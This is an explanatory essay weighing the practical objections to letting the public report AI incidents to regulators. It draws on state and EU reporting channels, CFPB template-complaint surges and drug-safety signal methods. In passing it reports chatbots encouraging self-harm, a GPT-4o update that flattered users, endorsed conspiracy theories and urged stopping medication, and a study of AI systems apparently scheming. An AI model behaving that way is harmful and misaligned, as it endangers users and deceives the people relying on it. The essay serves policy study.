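# Noise, verification and triage as arguments against public AI incident reporting

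## Public reporting of AI incidents and the practical case against it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, contributes to or nearly causes harm. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives two examples from the spring of 2023. A US charity for people with eating disorders withdrew a chatbot that had reportedly given them harmful advice, and a fake AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed the stock market down. California, Texas and the European Union now let anyone report such harm directly to an authority. A public report is one filed by someone with no legal duty to file it, such as a user, victim, bystander or outside researcher.

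The practical objection to public reporting is that a regulator's small staff may receive more reports than it can read, many of them repeats and many impossible to check. One can raise this objection and still accept that the people reporting see real harms.

### What counts as an incident, and who reports it

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that editors compile largely from press coverage, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an event can enter the catalogue before anyone has proved it happened.

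Counting near misses as incidents greatly increases the volume of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them in its working definition and cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. A rule limited to actual harm would have excluded those reports. Laws that require companies to report cover even narrower categories, such as the EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident", which is limited to a short list of grave events such as a loss of control that causes injury or death.

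What counts as one incident is also unsettled. When a chatbot gives the same bad advice to a thousand people, a regulator could log one incident or a thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as open. A duplicate is either another report of an event already reported or a copied text filed as if it described a new event. Without a clear counting rule, the line between a duplicate and a new incident is also unclear.

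Authorities receive reports from the public as well as from developers and employees, who know much more than the public does. The law requires developers to report. Under California's SB 53, a company has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The company can check its own records of what the system did.

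Employees who blow the whistle have inside knowledge and need protection from their employer. SB 53's whistleblower rules concern catastrophic risk, with a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. In the EU, people with a professional connection to an AI provider can use the European Commission's *AI Act whistleblower tool*, an anonymous inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions. Members of the public usually know only what appeared on their screens and what happened to them afterwards.

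### The channels now open

California's channel is the one built around incidents as such. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, obliges the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a reporting mechanism for the public and for frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced models. In the text that Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces, a report has to include four things:

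- the date of the critical safety incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as one;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company.

The items on the statutory list are easier for an AI lab to provide than for a member of the public. An outsider can rarely know whether a model was in internal use, and has to argue how the incident should be legally classified before describing what went wrong. The list also omits the model's name, its version and any supporting evidence, which an investigator would probably want first.

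Developers and members of the public both file confidentially through one secure portal, which the public can reach from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, so staff can legally leave a public report unread. With this discretion, California has in effect addressed the worry about overload in advance.

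Outsiders will have trouble finding out how the office uses that discretion, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This duty does not require the office to disclose how many public reports it received or how many were never opened. The register entry for the annual report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

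Much about how reporting will work in practice is still undecided. Triage is the first sorting of reports, which determines which ones staff investigate, set aside or pass on. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list it among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement SB 53. They add that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

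In the EU the public has a right to complain about a breach of the law, which is different from reporting an incident. Under Article 85 of the AI Act (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that complainants need no professional link to the provider, so consumers and public interest groups qualify.

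The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. People can now use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to file complaints about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises itself. They have to identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The office treats complaints confidentially and tells people when a complaint falls outside its remit.

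According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, that remit mainly covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines such as YouTube and TikTok. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. The form also excludes the duties of general-purpose model makers under Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to report serious incidents, so a member of the public cannot use it to complain that a model maker failed to report one.

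Texas has two overlapping statutes. The first, in force since September 2025, appears in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025). It requires the attorney general to create a web page for complaints about AI systems, including allegations of unlawful harm or infringement of constitutional rights, and to share the complaints with the state's information resources department.

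Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, the attorney general must also run an online complaint mechanism for consumers. If a complaint alleges a violation, the attorney general may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. The company may then have to describe the system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. In practice, AI complaints go through the office's privacy form, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. The attorney general warns on the same page that complaints are open to the public and that the complainant may hear nothing more.

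### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the practical case against channels like these runs as follows.

1. Reports will exceed the authority's capacity to examine them, and a backlog of unexamined reports will build up.
2. Many reports will be copies, unfounded or filed for gain. They will add to the noise, meaning reports that tell the authority nothing it can use.
3. The reporter usually lacks the facts needed for verification, which means establishing that the event happened and that the AI system had the part in it that the report alleges.
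4. Unexamined reports do harm, because they bury serious ones and mislead readers if the authority publishes them.
5. No affordable design cures this.

The public should therefore not report AI incidents directly to an authority. People could still complain to the company, as most consumers already do. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll on product problems in general, in which 81% of those affected had told the retailer or service provider and only 10% had told a government agency.

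The last premise holds only if some obvious remedies would fail. One is a severity threshold, a minimum level of harm or danger below which the authority does not require or accept a report. Another is developer-first routing, a rule that reports must go to the company responsible before an authority will accept them.

Most of this argument can be found in writing on AI reporting, but mostly as design advice, and mostly in work that recommends letting the public report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid the groundwork for SB 53's approach, treats staff as a precondition for any reporting system. It cites an estimate that reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. That estimate covers reports from organisations with a legal duty to file them, not from the public, and the California report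 concludes that the benefits likely far exceed the cost. Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that useless reports overwhelm the system. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting mandate may burden the receiving authority, particularly if people have to review each report by hand.

Most of these warnings concern what should be reportable, and would apply equally if only companies filed reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes closer to objecting to public reporters. In its discussion of who should report, it calls for weighing the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them.

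Another argument against public reporting is that it could produce too much noise. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, over-inclusive criteria in other fields "risk drowning signal in noise". A signal here is a pattern across many reports that justifies investigation but does not prove cause. Wei and Heim add that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system meant for safety. Some reports are repeated for innocent reasons. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that someone whose discovery affects several companies' models must fill in a separate form for each. The suspicion that people will file reports for gain comes more from other fields, especially from the surge of complaints in US consumer finance.

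The best evidence on missing facts also comes from Longpre and colleagues, who consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, has several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Yet most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms are partly at fault, since ordinary users know which app they were using and which country they were in. Other gaps are harder to close. Wei and Heim observe that anonymous reports can make follow-up difficult or impossible, and Sidhu and colleagues find little work on how to help reporters with limited technical knowledge.

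A reporter's lack of knowledge matters less when the authority can get the missing information from the company. In Texas, the attorney general can demand technical details from the company, so a complaint with little detail can be enough to start with. SB 53's reporting provisions don't give Cal OES an equivalent power over the company that a public report is about.

The harm from publication also varies by state. California keeps reports confidential, so an unverified one can hardly mislead the public there, whereas in Texas anyone can read a complaint that no official has assessed. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and they built their own system to avoid storing reports centrally.

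### The case for letting the public report

The fullest proposal that includes the public is a hybrid one by Dixon and Frase at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It combines mandatory reporting of certain incidents by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups under clear guidelines, and "citizen reporting" by the public, journalists and watchdogs. Dixon and Frase argue that none of the three is enough on its own. Mandates miss incidents the legislature did not foresee, and voluntary schemes in healthcare brought in few reports. Citizen reporting, on which the existing AI incident databases mainly rely, is "invaluable, but insufficient", because nothing guarantees that anyone will report a given event. Frase has a stake in this, as a board member of the organisation that oversees the AI Incident Database.

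Wei and Heim reach a compatible view from nine safety-critical industries, where knowledge of an incident is often scattered among several parties. They cite an emergency-room study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients, their families and hospital risk managers helped find others. A study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, offers limited evidence of the same pattern in AI. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents, though those people may not have been members of the public.

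Supporters of public reporting therefore accept much of the first four premises but reject the fifth. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. This limits which harms people may report without restricting who may report them. Opponents of public reporting tend to overlook this combination.

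Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, accept reports of every kind of flaw and incident. They use the form to sort reports. Three yes-or-no questions at the start determine which later questions appear, and only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. They have tried prototypes on security researchers, who are better informed than most of the public, but have not yet measured whether the form speeds up triage. Their confidence that good design will cope is therefore still a prediction, as is the claim that it cannot.

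## How many reports arrive, and how many are copies or filed for gain

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database or to AIAAIC, a similar catalogue of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. For *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. Editors at both catalogues review submissions before publishing them, and people who report get nothing in return. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905.

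The AI Incident Database has nearly tripled in size since then. In mid-November 2026 the newest record on its front page was Incident 1828, although the true total is a little lower because editors retire a number when they merge two records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 109 records between February and April 2026. They added another 148 in the next three months. Atherton warns against reading much into such figures, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, a search of older news from Kosovo produced a cluster of records.

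The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger because software fills it from the news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the monitor works. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then decide whether each group describes an incident, a hazard or neither. The system processes articles in four-day windows, so later coverage of an event can become a second entry.

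This produces many copies. Two entries dated 4 December 2026 describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained. The monitor takes no submissions from the public, so public reporters did not cause this noise.

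### How editors handle repeated reports

Human editors at the AI Incident Database distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a source document, usually a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to first search for an existing record of the event. If there is one, they add the second article, later lawsuit or regulator's notice to it. A new event involving the same system, a similar cause and similar harm can be entered as a "variant".

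A new record requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the editors had sorted 4,743 reports into 962 incidents by March 2025, with between one and 58 reports each. About four in five reports concerned an event that another report already covered. The editors want these duplicates because a second source can confirm the first or add to it, but duplicates become a burden when staff have to examine each report from scratch.

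The database has had a backlog even at this modest volume. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) reports a single check of the review queue. Most of the full reports were one or two weeks old, but many of the links sent without a full report were one or two years old. This supports the first premise on a small scale and suggests that a backlog fills up with the reports that leave most of the work to the editor.

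### Why an official portal could receive far more

A small number of people submit most of the reports. Agarwal and Nene found that the top seven submitters, counting all anonymous ones as one, accounted for about 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions the database had received by spring 2026. Most submitters send only one report, and Richards and colleagues note that the most prolific are current or former editors. The typical contributor passes on a news article about an incident. Few are victims or witnesses, the people a public portal is meant to reach.

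An incident can also drop out at any of six steps on its way into a public database, in the account that Mengesha and colleagues give:

1. The harm has to be detectable.
2. Someone has to recognise that AI was involved.
3. A record of it has to exist and survive.
4. The record has to reach a person who reports it.
5. The database has to pick up that report.
6. The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

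Reports tend to cover dramatic events that happen to articulate English speakers and to miss slow or scattered harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, where no victim can afford to sue and no journalist takes an interest.

Many incidents can go unreported. The same researchers estimate that in 2025 US users had about 4 million conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year, three of which summarised a wider pattern. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but even if it is ten times too high, there were about 400,000 such conversations.

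A victim who reports directly to an authority skips several of these steps, since no journalist has to take up the story first. So the low counts in voluntary databases are no reason to expect few reports through a portal. There may still be few, because people may not know the portal exists or see any point in using it. A better guide is the number of reports made to an official channel that is well known and can get people something they want.

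### The surge at the US consumer finance bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces US consumer finance law and takes complaints about financial companies. It forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which has 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if it needs longer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) traces the growth in complaints:

| Year | Complaints received |
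|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025 the Bureau received more complaints every eight hours than all the submissions the AI Incident Database had received by the spring of 2026.

About 88% of the 2025 complaints, roughly 5.8 million, concerned credit reporting, up from roughly 150,000 in 2019. Credit reporting companies, mainly Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep the records of people's borrowing that lenders check before making a loan. Complaints about everything else grew much more slowly, roughly quadrupling to about 830,000 (calculated by subtraction).

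The Bureau had no large backlog, contrary to what the first premise implies. On 2 March 2026, 0.03% of the 2025 complaints, about 2,000, were still waiting for it to act. It had sent 90% of the year's complaints to companies, nearly all of those within a day, because it mostly forwards complaints automatically and leaves the company to answer them. An AI authority might be able to copy this approach if it only passed reports on, but not if it wanted to investigate incidents itself.

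The Bureau can receive 6.6 million complaints without a backlog, but the surge still caused problems. According to the CFPB, it has become harder for the Bureau and companies to deal with genuine grievances, and fraudulent complaints make it harder to use the data to spot risks in the market.

In a separate statement, the CFPB blames overlapping causes: credit repair firms that use the complaint system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that file on people's behalf, and new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores.

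### What a filer gains from a copied dispute

A missed payment on a credit record can make borrowing more expensive for years, so getting it deleted is worth money even if the record is accurate. "Credit washing" means disputing accurate entries as errors or identity theft until the credit reporting company removes them. US law makes this tempting because the company must block the disputed information within four business days of receiving a consumer's identity theft report, which removes the debt from the record even if no theft occurred.

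Copying makes the method cheap. One popular letter sells online for $5 to $15, according to *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers* (McKenna, 2026). A credit repair firm can write one letter and reuse it for every client, changing only the list of accounts.

Some of the people filing are themselves victims of the trade. In January 2025 the Bureau took action against Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App. A template complaint about Cash App appeared the same day, and 9,793 copies arrived the next day. Influencers sold templates for complaints about Cash App and Zelle, another payment service, for $77 to $87 each, falsely promising automatic payouts. The companies traced more than 61,000 complaints to the campaign. An AI authority that announced an investigation of a popular chatbot could face a similar rush overnight, and would not be prepared for it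 if it had staffed for average volume.

### How much of the text is copied

McKenna, who writes about fraud, prepared the study with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It covers every complaint narrative that the Bureau published between March 2015 and July 2026, about 3.8 million in all. McKenna first converted the text to lower case and replaced dates, amounts and redactions with standard markers, so that matches depended only on wording. The share of narratives that matched another word for word rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 59.3% in 2025. Counting close variations as the same letter, 204 letters supplied nearly a quarter of all the narratives.

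McKenna calculates that chance would produce identical narratives only if they were shorter than about 43 characters. All the most copied letters are longer, so coincidence can't explain them. Some also contain signs of how they were produced. One includes the words "CLIENT NAME" where software should have inserted a name, and 103 narratives still contain a chatbot's opening reply.

The headline figure covers only the 22.4% of complaints with a published narrative, and publication requires the consumer's consent, so the rest may differ. Exact matching also counts a person who sends the same letter to all three big credit reporting companies as three copies, which is a sensible thing to do when all three hold the same error. McKenna's stricter measure counts only longer narratives and requires a letter, or a close variation of it, to appear in at least three states on at least three dates.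 On that measure, the share for 2025 was still 54.2%.

These figures also suggest that AI sped up an existing trade in copied letters rather than causing the surge. By the stricter measure, copied letters made up more than a tenth of narratives in 2020 and more than a third in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. McKenna links the jump in 2022 to dispute letters that spread on social media, and the later acceleration to software that rewrites letters automatically.

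McKenna's claim that copied complaints get better results is weaker. Copied complaints ended in non-monetary relief, such as a correction or deletion, 45.8% of the time, against 20.6% for the rest. But 90% of the copied complaints in this comparison were about the big three credit reporting companies, against 40% of the others. In 2025, 40% of all credit reporting complaints ended in non-monetary relief, compared with 3% of mortgage complaints. Much of the gap may therefore come from which companies the complaints were about. A fair test would compare copied and original complaints about the same company and the same kind of problem.

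### Whether copied complaints are false

Consumer advocates reject the Bureau's account. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argues that errors in credit records raise people's costs throughout their financial lives. It also objects that the Bureau has not produced evidence of widespread abuse or explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate complaint.

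McKenna's study is strong evidence of mass copying, but it can't show whether the claims are false, as McKenna accepts. Someone with a real error on file and no legal training might well copy a letter. The US Federal Trade Commission publishes a sample letter for this purpose, and 2,572 of the copied complaints are that sample with "dispute" changed to "delete".

The Bureau's figures partly support the advocates. Complaints that the big three closed with non-monetary relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025, and the companies told the CFPB that they were correcting or deleting more inaccurate entries than before. If the entries were inaccurate, many complaints were justified. But the companies may sometimes delete an entry because checking it would cost more.

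In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints on suspicion of fraud, roughly 8% of those the Bureau sent them. The share that was actually false could be well above 8% or below it, because the companies are judging complaints against themselves and a single credit reporting company made more than 90% of these returns. Companies also returned about 302,200 complaints as duplicates, which the Bureau leaves out of its totals.

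So the second premise is right about copies and filing for gain, at least in consumer finance. It is wrong if it means that every copy is noise, because a thousand identical letters may come from a thousand people with the same genuine problem.

### Finding copies by machine

One analyst can now compare millions of narratives to group copies, but software that rewords complaints makes this harder. In one group of 9,617 complaints that McKenna identified, 9,345 had unique wording, so a search for exact copies would have missed them. McKenna found them by also counting texts that were at least 82% alike as copies.

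AI incidents are harder to group, because people describe the same event in different words. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) grouped 895 social media reports of AI systems apparently scheming. Software first grouped posts with similar meanings, then merged groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. The researchers then checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that the method can miss duplicates or merge separate incidents.

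For a safety authority, wrongly merging reports is probably the worse mistake. Two people harmed in the same way by the same chatbot will tend to write similar reports, and software that treats the second as a copy will hide a victim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable. An authority can limit the damage by linking similar reports without deleting any, so that staff can read one and still know how many people sent similar ones.

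### Identity checks

The Bureau's main response in 2026 has been to check who is complaining. People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile number. Third parties must disclose their involvement, and the Bureau also plans to check postal addresses. It has also told consumers to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first.

These checks work best against impersonation. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the Credit Glory network, which had allegedly filed identity theft reports without its customers' knowledge. Two-factor login should make that harder, because a firm would need the customer's phone or a supply of its own phone numbers.

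Most copied complaints probably don't involve impersonation, however. Companies confirmed that the named person was a customer in about 5.4 million of the 6 million complaints they received. A real customer who pastes in a bought letter will pass every identity check. The disclosure rule depends on the honesty of the firms it targets, and about 70,000 narratives already include an unprompted statement that no third party was involved, often in the same stock phrases. Address checks may weed out invented people, but they can't show whether a debt is genuine.

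It is too early to measure the results. McKenna counted fewer copies for 2026, but narratives appear after a delay, and a copy can be recognized only once the report it matches is also published.

The National Consumer Law Center sees the checks as barriers to people who need help. They could do more harm in AI incident reporting, because a person reporting a sexual deepfake, or a contractor worried about losing work, may be unwilling to give a phone number. An authority could accept anonymous reports and give priority to verified ones, though organised filers would soon learn to get theirs verified.

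### Who would gain from filing AI incident reports

Few people who report an AI incident stand to gain anything as direct as a cleaner credit record. What they gain depends on what the authority does with the report. California's law promises them no remedy, so there is little reason for anyone to sell them report templates.

Texas's public complaints and its power to demand information from companies give people with an interest in the outcome more to gain from filing. A person suing an AI company might file hoping the state will find useful evidence, and a competitor might file to put an allegation on the public record. Both motives are guesses based on how the law works, and no one has documented such filings there.

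Campaigning gives more reason to worry. Atherton's list of the AI Incident Database's records for mid-2026 includes reports that accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about US AI policy, and that a tool allegedly backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules. People who can mass-produce responses to a consultation can also mass-produce incident reports. California's annual summary will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed, which should make its figures harder to inflate.

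The closest parallel to credit disputes would be complaints about automated decisions. In one recorded incident, the moderation system of Discord, a chat platform, reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. If filing an incident report could get an account restored, wrongly banned users would have good reason to file, but so would users who deserved their bans, and others could sell them templates for their reports. An authority could avoid this by refusing to settle individual disputes, but honest victims would then also have less reason to report. Agarwal and Nene list the lack of any incentive as one likely cause of under-reporting.

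## What an unverified report can and cannot show

Verifying that an event happened is usually easier than verifying the AI system's part in it. A user may have a screenshot of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a drug and a hospital record of an overdose, but neither proves that the user took the dose because of the chatbot.

Sidhu and colleagues list the records a company should keep so that someone can reconstruct an incident later. They include the system's inputs and outputs, the model version, the settings, and a dated history of changes to the model, its safeguards and the tools it can use. An ordinary user can supply only some of what an investigator needs:

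| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What a user can usually supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which system to examine | The app's name and the date, seldom the exact version |
| Prompts and replies | What the system produced | A saved conversation or screenshots, which someone could have edited |
| Logs | Whether the conversation is genuine, and what the system did | Nothing, because the company holds them |
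| Deployment settings | Which hidden instructions, safeguards and tools were active | Only the settings visible in the app |
| Evidence of harm | That the event happened | Medical records, bank statements, messages |
| Evidence of cause | Whether the harm would have happened anyway | A personal account, sometimes a witness |

The third premise is therefore right that reporters lack many of the facts, but they can often say where the facts are. If the company has kept its logs, it should be able to find the model's version and settings from an account name and the time of the conversation. Sometimes the user knows more than the company. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to monitor everything users give a model to work with. A person who runs a downloaded model at home may have the only record.

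A report also becomes harder to verify once the product changes. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025). An official who opened one of those complaints in June could not have tested it on the live product. Even the same version of a chatbot may answer a question differently the second time, so failing to reproduce a reply doesn't show that the reporter made it up.

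### How medicine regulators use unverified reports

Drug and vaccine regulators have faced this problem for decades. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in its Adverse Event Reporting System, FAERS. Manufacturers must report to it, and health workers and consumers can choose to. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run a separate system for vaccines, VAERS. The UK's medicines regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme, which has taken reports from patients nationwide since 2005.

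A person reporting to any of these systems doesn't have to prove that the product caused the illness. Staff search the reports for a reaction that appears unusually often with one product, then investigate that pairing with better data.

The discovery that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, began with doctors noticing individual cases. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

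The follow-up depends on data that reports can't provide. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink uses the medical records of large healthcare organisations, so researchers know how many people had a vaccine and how many of them fell ill. Regulators have nothing comparable for AI. The nearest equivalent is the usage data that developers hold, so an AI authority that copied VAERS would also need a way to obtain that data. Without it, the authority could notice a suspicious pattern but might never find out what caused it.

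### Measuring disproportion

A simple way to look for such patterns is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares how often a harm appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the product that mention the harm, and *b* is the number that do not. *c* and *d* are the corresponding counts for all other products. A ratio of 1 means that the same share of reports mention the harm in both groups.

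Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001). They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, at least three reports mentioned the reaction, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, was at least 4.

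In an invented example, an authority has 2,000 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which say it encouraged self-harm, and 10,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of which say the same. The shares are 2% and 0.5%, so the ratio is 4. The chi-squared value is about 50, and the result easily passes all three tests.

Staff then discover that 30 of the 40 reports are copies of a single letter. After staff remove those 30, 10 of the remaining 1,970 reports mention self-harm, or about 0.51%. The ratio falls to about 1, so the signal disappears.

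Copies can also hide a signal. Suppose all 40 self-harm reports were original, but a campaign over banned accounts sent the authority another 6,000 reports about the same chatbot. Self-harm would now appear in 40 of 8,000 reports, or 0.5%, and the ratio would again be 1. The authority would miss the problem even though every self-harm report was true. Staff therefore need to group copies of every kind of complaint, including those that look harmless, before they calculate anything.

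Neither a ratio of 4 nor a ratio of 1 measures how common the harm is among users, because the ratio compares reports with other reports and doesn't include the number of users. If the chatbot in the example had 50 million users, 2% of them would be a million people, but the authority has heard from only 40. The number of users harmed could be far higher than 40, because most people never report, or lower, because some of the 40 may be mistaken. The ratio can also rise without any change in the chatbot, for example if a news story about self-harm prompts more people to report it, or if users of rival products complain about it less.

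### Whether the public's reports are any good

The best evidence on the quality of lay reports comes from the Yellow Card scheme. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals, all from the first two years of nationwide patient reporting. About the same share of each group's reports were serious. Patients described their reactions in more detail and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives.

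The evaluation also tested whether patients' reports helped to find signals. When Avery and colleagues added patients' reports to the professionals' reports, some potential signals disappeared through the kind of dilution described above, but more new ones appeared. These included 47 serious reactions that the official product information did not list. They were leads rather than confirmed side effects, but they are good evidence that lay reports do more than add noise.

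The comparison makes AI reporting look a little better than it is, because a patient can usually name the medicine from the packet and describe the symptoms first-hand, whereas someone turned down for a loan may not know that an algorithm was involved.

People's motives for filing reports can also affect how many are filed. *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source* (Goodman and Nordin, 2006) found that a growing number of VAERS reports came from lawsuits. Litigation accounted for most reports about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and many of those about autism. A researcher who didn't know this could have mistaken the rise in reports for a change in children's health. An AI authority could guard against this error by asking people who file reports whether they are involved in a lawsuit, then calculating the ratio with and without the lawsuit-related reports.

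### When people treat reports as proof

In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's vaccine division, told staff in a memo about deaths reported to VAERS that at least 10 children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He did not share the data behind the claim, such as the children's ages, according to CBS News' *FDA official, without providing data, claims link between COVID-19 vaccines and pediatric deaths*. CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal* adds that the 10 came from 96 reported deaths between 2021 and 2024.

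According to the memo, FDA staff had reviewed the deaths and rated a link to the vaccine as likely, probable or possible, so Prasad was not simply counting raw reports. But a "possible" link does not show that a death happened "because of" the vaccine, and readers could not check the ratings. Twelve former FDA commissioners criticised the claims, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty Among Parents* (2025), which points out that anyone can file a VAERS report and that the system exists to generate hypotheses.

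In a second case, an outside researcher, Miller, analysed 2,605 infant deaths reported to VAERS between 1990 and 2019 and found that 75% had occurred within a week of vaccination. Miller conceded that this proved nothing but called the pattern "highly suggestive of a causal relationship", according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts study tying sudden infant death syndrome to vaccinations* (2026). The journal removed the paper in April 2026, citing serious flaws in Miller's use of VAERS data. Johnson (2026), a US senator, disputes the removal in a letter to the publisher.

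The 75% figure is weak evidence that vaccines caused the deaths, because parents and doctors are much more likely to report a death that comes two days after an injection than one that comes two months after. Reports would cluster in the first week even if vaccines caused none of the deaths. The same would happen with AI, since a family is more likely to connect a suicide with a chatbot if the last conversation was the night before. An authority should therefore expect reported harms to cluster soon after use whether or not the chatbot caused them.

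### Adding up individual reports about AI

Dai and colleagues propose doing for AI systems roughly what VAERS does for vaccines. In "aggregated individual reporting", people affected by a particular system report their experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. In mid-2025 they knew of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

They contrast VAERS with the CFPB's complaint system, in which a bank may settle a thousand complaints one at a time without anyone investigating why there were so many. They argue that this is a design choice, since academics have found worrying trends by analysing the same complaints together.

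The GPT-4o episode was an accidental version of their scheme. So many people posted and shared examples on Twitter that OpenAI could see the problem was widespread. At around the same time, Reddit users described partners and relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, and OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because the accounts appeared on Reddit as individual stories, though they acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix than a bad update. Social media favours problems that make a funny or shocking post, so a fault that affects a few people in a dull way may never spread.

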